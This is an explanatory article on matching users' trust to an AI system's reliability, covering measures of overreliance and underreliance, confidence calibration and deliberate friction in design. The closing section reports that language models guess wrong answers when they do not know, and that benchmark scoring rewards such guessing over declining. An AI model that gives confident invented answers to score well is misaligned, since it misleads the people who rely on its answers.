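# Matching users' trust to an AI system's reliability, and using deliberate friction when the stakes are high

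## What it means for trust to match reliability

People who take advice from an AI system have to decide how far to believe each answer. Researchers describe a person's trust as calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the system is right. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, credits this idea to work by Muir in 1987. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers and psychologists who studied autopilots, alarms and factory controllers.

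Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a man who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, might ask a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The combination can raise the risk of bleeding, so a good answer would warn him and suggest that he ask a pharmacist. If the chatbot says the combination is harmless and he takes the ibuprofen, that is overreliance, because he accepted wrong output. If the chatbot correctly warns him but he ignores it because last week's warning about a cough syrup came to nothing, that is underreliance, because he rejected correct output. Appropriate reliance is hard for him because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

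### Trust, reliance and reliability

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what a person feels about a system and what the person does with it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the user's expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, changing or rejecting the system's output. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what they do.

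Earlier writers had often defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See objected that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. So when users report high trust in a survey, that is weak evidence about what they do with a particular answer.

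A system's reliability is how often it is right on a stated kind of case under stated conditions, and the figure means little without both. Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, put 40 invented surgical cases to the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5, twice on one day in October 2025. Each case contained at least one known drug interaction. They judged 76 of the 80 answers (95%) correct. But they included no harmless combinations, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives false warnings. The four faulty answers came from four different cases, so ChatGPT answered each of those four questions fully in one run and incompletely in the other, even though the wording was identical.

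Reported accuracy differs for other kinds of question about medicines. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on four questions that patients might ask about cancer tablets. For older chatbots, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* lists results from 50% on general drug enquiries to about 84% on dosage. These figures come from different models and scoring rules, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. With results this varied, an estimate of chatbots' reliability on medicines is useful only if it specifies the system and the type of question.

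### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See described the match between trust and a system's capability with three properties.

Calibration is how closely a user's trust matches what the system can do. Users overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to, and it has two forms. Functional specificity means trusting each function of a system separately, so a person might believe a chatbot about a common pair of drugs but doubt it about a list of six. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next, for instance after a model update or when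 a question turns to an unfamiliar topic.

Lee and See cite experiments in which some operators' trust changed a good deal as the automation got better or worse, while others' barely changed.

A user's trust can be right on average and still be too high or too low for nearly every answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 easy questions, getting 95% right, and 100 hard ones, getting 50% right. It gives 190 + 50 = 240 right answers, or 80% overall. A user who expects every answer to have an 80% chance of being right has the correct average, but that trust is 15 percentage points too low for the easy questions and 30 too high for the hard ones.

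The consequences of this depend on what the user does. The table compares five ways of handling the 300 answers, assuming that a check always reveals whether an answer is right.

| What the user does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one answer in five at random | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Checks 100 answers chosen at random | 40 | 0 | 100 |
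| Checks the 100 hard answers | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks everything | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The user who rejects one answer in five accepts 80% of the system's answers, which exactly matches its reliability, but still makes 96 mistakes. A user who checks only the hard answers lets through a quarter as many errors as one who checks 100 at random, though both do the same amount of checking. The two differ in discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, which is distinct from a general readiness to accept answers.

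The gap in this example is invented, but real systems have similar gaps. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that were already old or small by the time of publication. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time when it had to pick which of two drugs interacted with a third, but only 71.3% of the time when it had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell less, from 84.9% to 80.0%. Part of the difference comes from the format, since a guess between two drugs is right half the time. Whatever the reason, for a patient with six prescriptions, an answer about the whole list deserves less trust than an answer about a pair, and how much less depends on the model.

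### Misuse and disuse, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called the two kinds of error misuse and disuse, terms that engineers still use. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

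According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a checker catches 95% of dangerous pairs of medicines and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and one question in 100 concerns a dangerous pair. In 10,000 questions, users see 95 genuine warnings and 495 false ones. People who learn that about five warnings in six are false will start to dismiss them, including the genuine ones. The ChatGPT test lacked harmless cases, so it didn't measure how often ChatGPT gives false warnings, and without that rate it is hard to predict how patients would respond to its warnings.

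Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight monitoring and tracking tasks. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and other instruments never were. The aid displayed six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them; 23.1% followed all six, and only one student followed none. The aid also did not announce six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had worked without it from the start.

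The same students underestimated the aid. It was right 94% of the time, but they put the figure at about 81 or 82%. Their opinions alone would have suggested that they trusted it too little, yet they relied on it too much when its instructions were wrong. Taking the aid away would have been a poor remedy, because over the whole session they gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with it and 83.68 without it. These were undergraduates in a laboratory with nothing at risk, so the exact rates should not be applied to pilots or patients. The more durable result is that people can rely too much on a system even while they underestimate its reliability.

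Algorithm aversion looks like the reverse. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether their cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. The model's forecasts were more accurate in all five studies, and human forecasts of business students' performance had 15 to 29% more error. Yet people who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In the first study, their confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 in a control group that had seen neither forecaster perform. Seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested for this effect.

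Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both forecasters at work, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even participants who had seen the model do better were less willing to bet on it in all four comparisons, though one of the four differences was small enough to be chance.

Skitka's students underrated the aid and followed it anyway, which does not fit the scheme in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), where automation bias counts as too much trust and algorithm aversion as too little. Skitka's set-up also differed from that of Dietvorst and colleagues in ways that probably matter. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true outcome after every practice forecast, then asked for one choice that covered all the paid forecasts to come. Skitka's students decided event by event while they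 steered, and they could notice an error only if they looked at the instruments. Plausibly, people turn away from a system when they see its errors and otherwise keep their habits, though neither experiment tested this directly. If so, the same person could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion with the same chatbot, and a designer who simply raises or lowers trust would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

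Alberdi (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" suggests a cause, which leads organisations to favour training and new procedures that leave other causes untouched. Here, overreliance means only that the output was wrong and the user accepted it, whatever the reason. The man with the sore back, for example, may have been in a hurry or may have had no way to check.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

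Machine-learning researchers call a model "calibrated" if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibrated trust is a property of the user, and neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A user may ignore accurate confidence figures, or may have well-calibrated trust in a system that displays no confidence, having learned from long use where it fails.

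A perfectly calibrated model can have the same weakness as a user who trusts every answer at 80%. If it attached 80% confidence to each of the 300 answers in the example above, its confidence would match its accuracy but would not help anyone find the 60 wrong answers. Stated confidence is useful only if it is lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones and the user acts on the difference.

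### Friction

Friction is a step, pause or question that a designer adds to keep users from accepting output automatically. Before answering a question about medication, for example, a chatbot might ask what else the user takes or what they expect the answer to be. Interface designers, by contrast, usually try to remove extra clicks and delays, because people give up on tools that slow them down.

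The argument for deliberate friction starts from cases like Skitka's. Her students had instruments on the same screen as the aid, and they knew the instruments were accurate. They could have caught the aid's errors, but nothing in the task made them stop and look. When accepting an answer takes no effort, better information elsewhere on the screen may change very little. A well-placed interruption gives the user a chance to use it.

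Friction also delays users when the system is right. On questions where a system is right 95% of the time, 19 in 20 interruptions delay a correct answer; where it is right half the time, one in two does. The stakes also matter, because a wrong film recommendation wastes an evening, while a wrong answer about bleeding may do much more harm. Adding friction before users accept an answer only addresses overreliance. It doesn't help a user who dismisses a correct warning, and it could give them another reason to ignore the system.

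A designer naturally starts by measuring reliance, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change has helped. The designer next finds out how reliable the system is on each kind of question and tells users, then adds explanations and sources they can check. If people still accept too many wrong answers, the designer has to decide when to add friction and what form it should take: getting users to think before they accept, slowing the system down, or asking for confirmation before an AI agent (software that acts for the user, for example by sending messages or deleting files) goes ahead. Some errors will still get through, so users also need recourse, meaning a way to check, correct, undo or appeal the outcome. Testing with real users comes last and has to run for some time, because people who read a prompt carefully on the first day may click through it a month later.

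## Measuring whether users rely on the system appropriately

Researchers who want to know whether people rely on an AI system appropriately need two facts about each decision: whether the advice was right, and whether the user accepted it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot gets 80 of them right. The four possible outcomes might divide like this:

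| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

This user relied on the chatbot appropriately 80 times, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepted, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejected, which here is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

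Some studies divide by all decisions instead. That would give 12% and 8%, making the two errors look about equally common, although this user accepts most of the wrong answers and rejects few of the right ones. The 12% would also fall if the chatbot improved, even if the user were no better at spotting its mistakes.

### Taking the user's first answer into account

The table counts every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, including those the user would have given without any advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios that avoid this, for studies in which people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reproduce the definitions:

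- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the user's final answer was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the user's final answer was still right.

The same 100 questions might look like this once the first answers are known:

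| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

RAIR is 22/30, or 73%, and RSR is 8/12, or 67%. The user had already given 8 of the 12 wrong answers before seeing the chatbot's, so they gave up a right answer because of the advice only 4 times. They used it to correct a wrong answer 22 times, which raised their accuracy from 62% to 80%.

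Both ratios leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, which here are 58 of the 100, including the 8 in which the chatbot confirmed a mistake. If a patient wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together and a chatbot agrees, the patient may be less likely to ask a pharmacist, but neither ratio would include this effect. Asking for a first answer may also make people think harder than they would with an ordinary chatbot, which is why designers sometimes use it as friction.

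RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions, which an average of the two would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples took good advice more often (a higher RAIR) than people who saw explanations based on features, but they also gave up their own right answers more often (a lower RSR) than people who saw no explanation.

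Researchers also use several competing schemes to label these outcomes, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). When right advice corrects a wrong first answer, the outcome is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Readers comparing studies should therefore check which cases each one counted rather than rely on the labels.

Two other common measures, switch fraction and weight of advice, use the first answer but don't depend on whether the advice was right. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) traces switch fraction to Yin and colleagues (2019) and weight of advice to Logg and colleagues (2019).

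The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. The user above disagreed with the chatbot 42 times and switched 26 times, so the switch fraction is 62%. Of those switches, 22 were to a right answer and 4 were to a wrong one.

Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. It is the distance the user moved towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

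weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a buyer first values a car at €10,000, the system estimates €14,000 and the buyer settles on €13,000, the weight is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the buyer ignored the advice, and 1 means the buyer adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Both measures show how much a system influences its users, but a high value is good only if the advice was right.

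### Why one overall score misleads

The simplest summary of the four-cell table is the share of decisions that end up correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses this share as its main measure of appropriate reliance. In the study, 240 adults in Germany and Austria each viewed 16 used-car listings with advice from GPT-5.1 and judged whether each car was reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

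Each participant saw one of four displays. One showed only the overall advice. The others added an explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both. The figures below are percentages of all decisions, with small differences due to rounding.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
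|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

By the measure in the last column, each addition improved appropriate reliance, and both together raised it by about five points. But someone who accepted all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups. Across the experiment, participants rejected correct advice about twice as often as incorrect advice.

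A little algebra separates the two possible sources of the improvement. Call the share of all advice that people accept A. Call the gap between the share of right advice they accept and the share of wrong advice they accept D, so that D is zero for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. When the advice is right 75% of the time, people accept A + 0.25D of the right advice and A − 0.75D of the wrong advice. Adding up the correct decisions gives:

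share correct = 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.375D

Between the plainest display and the richest, A rose from 64.9% to 74.1%, which accounts for 4.6 percentage points of improvement. D rose from 11.3 to 12.9 points, which accounts for 0.6. So about nine-tenths of the gain came from users accepting more advice, whether it was right or wrong. The remaining tenth may be due to chance, since Mishra and colleagues detected no difference in how either addition affected acceptance of right and wrong advice.

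Showing the separate assessments increased acceptance mostly on listings where the two assessments agreed, and changed almost nothing where they disagreed. When they agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the advice to be equally accurate either way. Participants couldn't discover this because they never learned which of their answers were right. In a real product, agreement might well predict accuracy, which would make the same reaction more sensible.

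### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory is a standard way to make the same separation. Its term for discrimination is "sensitivity", and a general readiness to accept is one form of "response bias".

Both measures start from the share of right advice accepted, called the hit rate, and the share of wrong advice accepted, called the false-alarm rate. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

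- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting. The medicines user accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.8. Someone who accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would have a d′ of about 2.6 and no bias.

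Pooling all participants' decisions in the used-car results gives a d′ of about 0.3 for the plainest display and 0.4 for the richest, both of which are poor. The bias changes more, from −0.31 to −0.56. These values are rough because each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, too few for a dependable figure per person. Like the algebra, they indicate that the richer display mainly made people more willing to accept advice.

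### When the two errors have different costs

Sensitivity and bias describe people's decisions but don't account for how harmful their mistakes are. With the richest display, people rejected 7.2 fewer right answers per 100 decisions than with the plainest, but accepted 2.0 more wrong ones. If accepting wrong advice does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it easily could for questions about medicines, the richest display is the worse of the two despite its higher score.

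Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, include the consequences of mistakes in their measure. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compare people's performance with what a perfectly rational person could achieve with the same information. They then divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where people should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

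Suppose a user answers 100 questions and scores one point for each right answer. Of these, 60 are general questions about medicines, which the chatbot gets right 90% of the time and the user alone 60%. The other 40 depend on the user's own medical history, and the chatbot gets these right 50% of the time and the user alone 70%.

1. A rational person who couldn't distinguish the two kinds of question would always follow the chatbot and expect 54 + 20 = 74 points. This is the baseline.
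2. A rational person who could distinguish them would follow the chatbot only on the general questions and expect 54 + 28 = 82 points. This is the benchmark.
3. The actual user follows the chatbot on 50 general questions and 30 personal ones, and can expect 73 points.
4. A rational person who also had to follow the chatbot 80 times would choose all 60 general questions and 20 personal ones, and expect 78 points.

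The user scores 9 points below the benchmark. They lose 4 of these points (82 − 78) by following the chatbot too often and 5 (78 − 73) by following it on the wrong questions. The user also does slightly worse than the baseline, much as the car buyers did worse than someone who accepted everything.

A general warning would not necessarily recover the 4 points. If this user followed the chatbot only 60 times but cut back evenly on both kinds of question, the expected score would drop to about 71. Following the chatbot less often would help only if the user could tell which of its answers to reject.

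All these calculations need known right answers, and Guo's also needs known costs and probabilities. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have neither. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. In a four-cell table this would count as right advice, correctly accepted. The table leaves out the hiker's real difficulty, which was deciding whether to take the shorter path, take the more sheltered path or wait.

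Benk and Sokol accept that measures of this kind suit well-defined problems. Whether two drugs interact is such a problem, and so is the price of a used car once experts have agreed on an answer, but whether to change careers is not. A study that scores career advice as right or wrong must first replace the person's question with a narrower one, and readers need to know what that question was.

### Writing, coding and other open-ended work

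Even a factual answer can be hard to fit into four cells. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a chatbot's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A chatbot might correctly warn the man on sertraline that ibuprofen raises his risk of bleeding, then wrongly add that taking it with food removes the risk. If he believes the whole reply, he has accepted one right claim and one wrong one.

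One solution is to count individual errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them planted false information. One task was to summarise a scientific article, with 11 planted errors, and another was to plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 20. The overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the person's final text.

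This score doesn't require a single right answer for the whole task, but it can miss overreliance. A very short summary will contain few errors even if its writer believed everything the chatbot said. In the trip task, the chatbot gave false details when people asked about the relevant topics, so someone who asked less could score better without checking anything. The score also doesn't measure underreliance, because it leaves out true statements that people wrongly rejected.

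Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying to see whether overreliance shows up while people work. In the trip task, people in the high-overreliance groups typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those in the low-overreliance groups did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. People who spent time reading the task at the start never appeared in a high-overreliance group. These are correlations. The researchers sorted many recorded sequences into clusters and kept the clusters that held up on further data. People who copy a lot may have checked the text first, so an assistant that interrupted everyone who pasted a paragraph would interrupt them too.

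Padmakumar and colleagues, who study programming, measure how much of the work a person hands over. Their offloading score compares the number of steps a person took, n, with the number the same job would have taken without AI, m:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

If a programmer finished a task in 150 steps with AI and would have needed 200 alone, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Nobody can observe those 200 steps, so the language model GPT-5.2 estimates how an average person would have done each AI-assisted step by hand. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of these estimated steps as plausible.

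To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application, expecting those with less time to rely on AI more. The average score was 0.451 with the short limit and 0.308 with the long one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI differed less clearly (p = 0.072), and self-reported mental effort hardly differed. However, a simple count of steps separated the groups nearly as well as the score did. AI-assisted steps made up 16.4% of the work under the short limit and 9.7% under the long one (p = 0.03), and counting them doesn't require imagining a day without AI.

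A high offloading score doesn't by itself mean overreliance, since the tool may be meant to take over dull work. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore compared the score with results from a quiz on how the finished program worked. Across all the developers, the link between offloading more and understanding less was weak (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and the researchers suggest that this group was using it to learn. That is plausible, but they picked the group out after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation needs to be tested on new data. A cut-off for overreliance based on that correlation could wrongly flag people who use AI to learn.

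### Asking people or watching them

Trust and reliance are different, but researchers often measure them in nearly the same way. Benk and Sokol point out that studies have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions as evidence about both. If researchers infer trust from acceptance, they can't discover that people accept advice they distrust, as Skitka's students did when they followed an aid they underrated.

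Questionnaires are only a rough guide to how much people rely on an AI system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether they followed it at the right times.

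Observing users' behavior is most useful when a designer wants to know whether a change prevents mistakes. A warning has failed if people report less trust but still accept the same wrong answers. Questionnaires and interviews are still useful for finding out why people accepted an answer, because researchers can't tell from a click whether the user checked carefully or gave up. To study calibrated trust, researchers have to ask people how much they trust particular answers and compare this with how often such answers are right.

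### A running estimate of the trust gap

Some designers would like a system to make that comparison continuously and step in when trust is too high or too low. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype chatbot that does this. At each step it estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts:

trust gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

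If the gap is above a threshold, the prototype treats the user as overtrusting and displays a reminder to check the output. If the gap is below the negative of that threshold, it treats the user as undertrusting and displays a message that the system generally performs well and the user can rely on it. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks.

Both inputs to the subtraction are weak. The trust estimate started with a questionnaire and then depended mostly on whether the user accepted each response, with a small weight for the user's own ratings, so it mixed attitude with behaviour. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. It then changed only when a human observer labelled an event as good or bad and entered how serious it was. The designers guessed the formulas that turned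 these labels into numbers and had not validated them.

Fifteen people used the prototype, for 144 recorded steps. All 15 sessions began in the undertrust range, before the chatbot had answered anything. Starting trust, calculated from questionnaire answers, averaged 0.658, far below the test score of 0.925. To match that score, a person would have had to average about 6.6 out of 7 on the questionnaire. There is no reason to treat that as the correct level of trust for a legal question, because a general test and a seven-point questionnaire measure different things. Yet the prototype encourages users in the undertrust range to rely on the system.

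Across all sessions, the gap passed the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps (72%). Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because the designers considered them the riskiest. They still produced the fewest alerts, at 64% of steps compared with 82% for financial tasks, because their gaps happened to be smaller. Timing also caused false alarms. In one legal session, the observer marked a response as faulty before the user had seen it. Estimated trustworthiness fell at once to 0.492 and the gap jumped to 0.384, which the log recorded as overtrust. The user's trust fell at the next step, after they had read the response.

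Ding and colleagues present the prototype as a way to find such problems and don't claim that it improves anyone's trust. They propose that a future version either start from evidence of how well the system does on the kind of task at hand or give no verdict until it has gathered enough evidence.

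## Finding out how reliable the system is and telling the user

Designers have to find out how reliable a system is before they can tell users how far to trust it, and one accuracy figure is rarely enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten invented medical scenarios, 60 times each. The models had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

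| Model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

Of the three models, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing what to do. A patient who had seen it identify an illness correctly would have little reason to suspect that its next piece of advice had only an even chance of being right. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would score differently, but testers would still need to test both skills.

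### Breaking results down by kind of case

The simplest remedy is to sort the test questions into kinds that users can recognise and report accuracy for each. Someone asking about medicines can tell whether a question concerns two drugs or six, so separate figures for pairs and for longer lists could change what they do. A breakdown by how often each drug appeared in the model's training data would help only the developer, because users can't tell how often that was.

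A test needs enough questions of each kind. If a chatbot gets 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. A tester who splits 200 questions into ten kinds therefore gets only a rough estimate for each.

A system's score also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The example chatbot in the first section scored 80% because two-thirds of its questions were easy. If two-thirds had been hard, it would have scored 65%. A published score applies to a group of users only if their questions resemble those in the test.

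For systems that give yes-or-no verdicts, testers also need to measure misses and false alarms separately. Suppose an app checks 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas, and calls them all harmless. It is 98% accurate but misses every melanoma. Testers should therefore also measure recall and precision. Recall is the share of melanomas that the app flags, which is zero here. Precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be melanomas.

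### Expected calibration error

Some systems attach a confidence figure to each answer. To find out whether those figures match reality, testers often compute expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group and weight it by the group's size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

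Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions:

| Stated confidence | Average | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 70–89% | 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 percentage points. The gap between the chatbot's average confidence (82.5%) and its overall accuracy (75%) is only 7.5 points, because the chatbot is underconfident in the lowest group and overconfident in the other two, so the errors partly cancel.

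The table reveals two problems that the ECE figure does not show. The chatbot is right 70% of the time whether it states 60% or 80% confidence, so a user gains nothing by preferring the 80% answers. It also stated about 95% confidence in 20 of its 50 wrong answers, and those are the ones a user is least likely to check.

A low ECE can also be misleading. If the chatbot in the first section reported 80% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero overall, but 15 points on the easy questions and 30 on the hard ones. Testers should calculate ECE separately for each kind of question and check whether confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

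A developer can get the confidence figures by asking the model how sure it is, reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement was a clear sign that the model was guessing, although any one of the dates would have looked like a fact on its own.

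Later training can make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, the further training that turns such a model into a product.

### Why models guess

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. This test of short factual questions counts declined questions separately from wrong answers.

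| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini across all questions, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the answers each model gave, 46% were right for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 of 48) and 24% for o4-mini (24 of 99), so even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right.

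Models from 2026 still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, for three models with similar scores on a general index of ability. Their "hallucination rates" were 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86% for GPT-5.5. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, so out of 100 questions it answered about 37 wrongly and declined about 6. These figures are second-hand and newer models have since appeared, but the spread suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily better at declining when it doesn't know.

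Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns patterns in text, such as spelling rules, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, and the model can learn them only if they appear in the data. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, and shows that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging.

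These errors are avoidable in principle, because a model can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this in later training. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a model 0.1 points on average, more than it would get for declining. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for declining, but its marking guide suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

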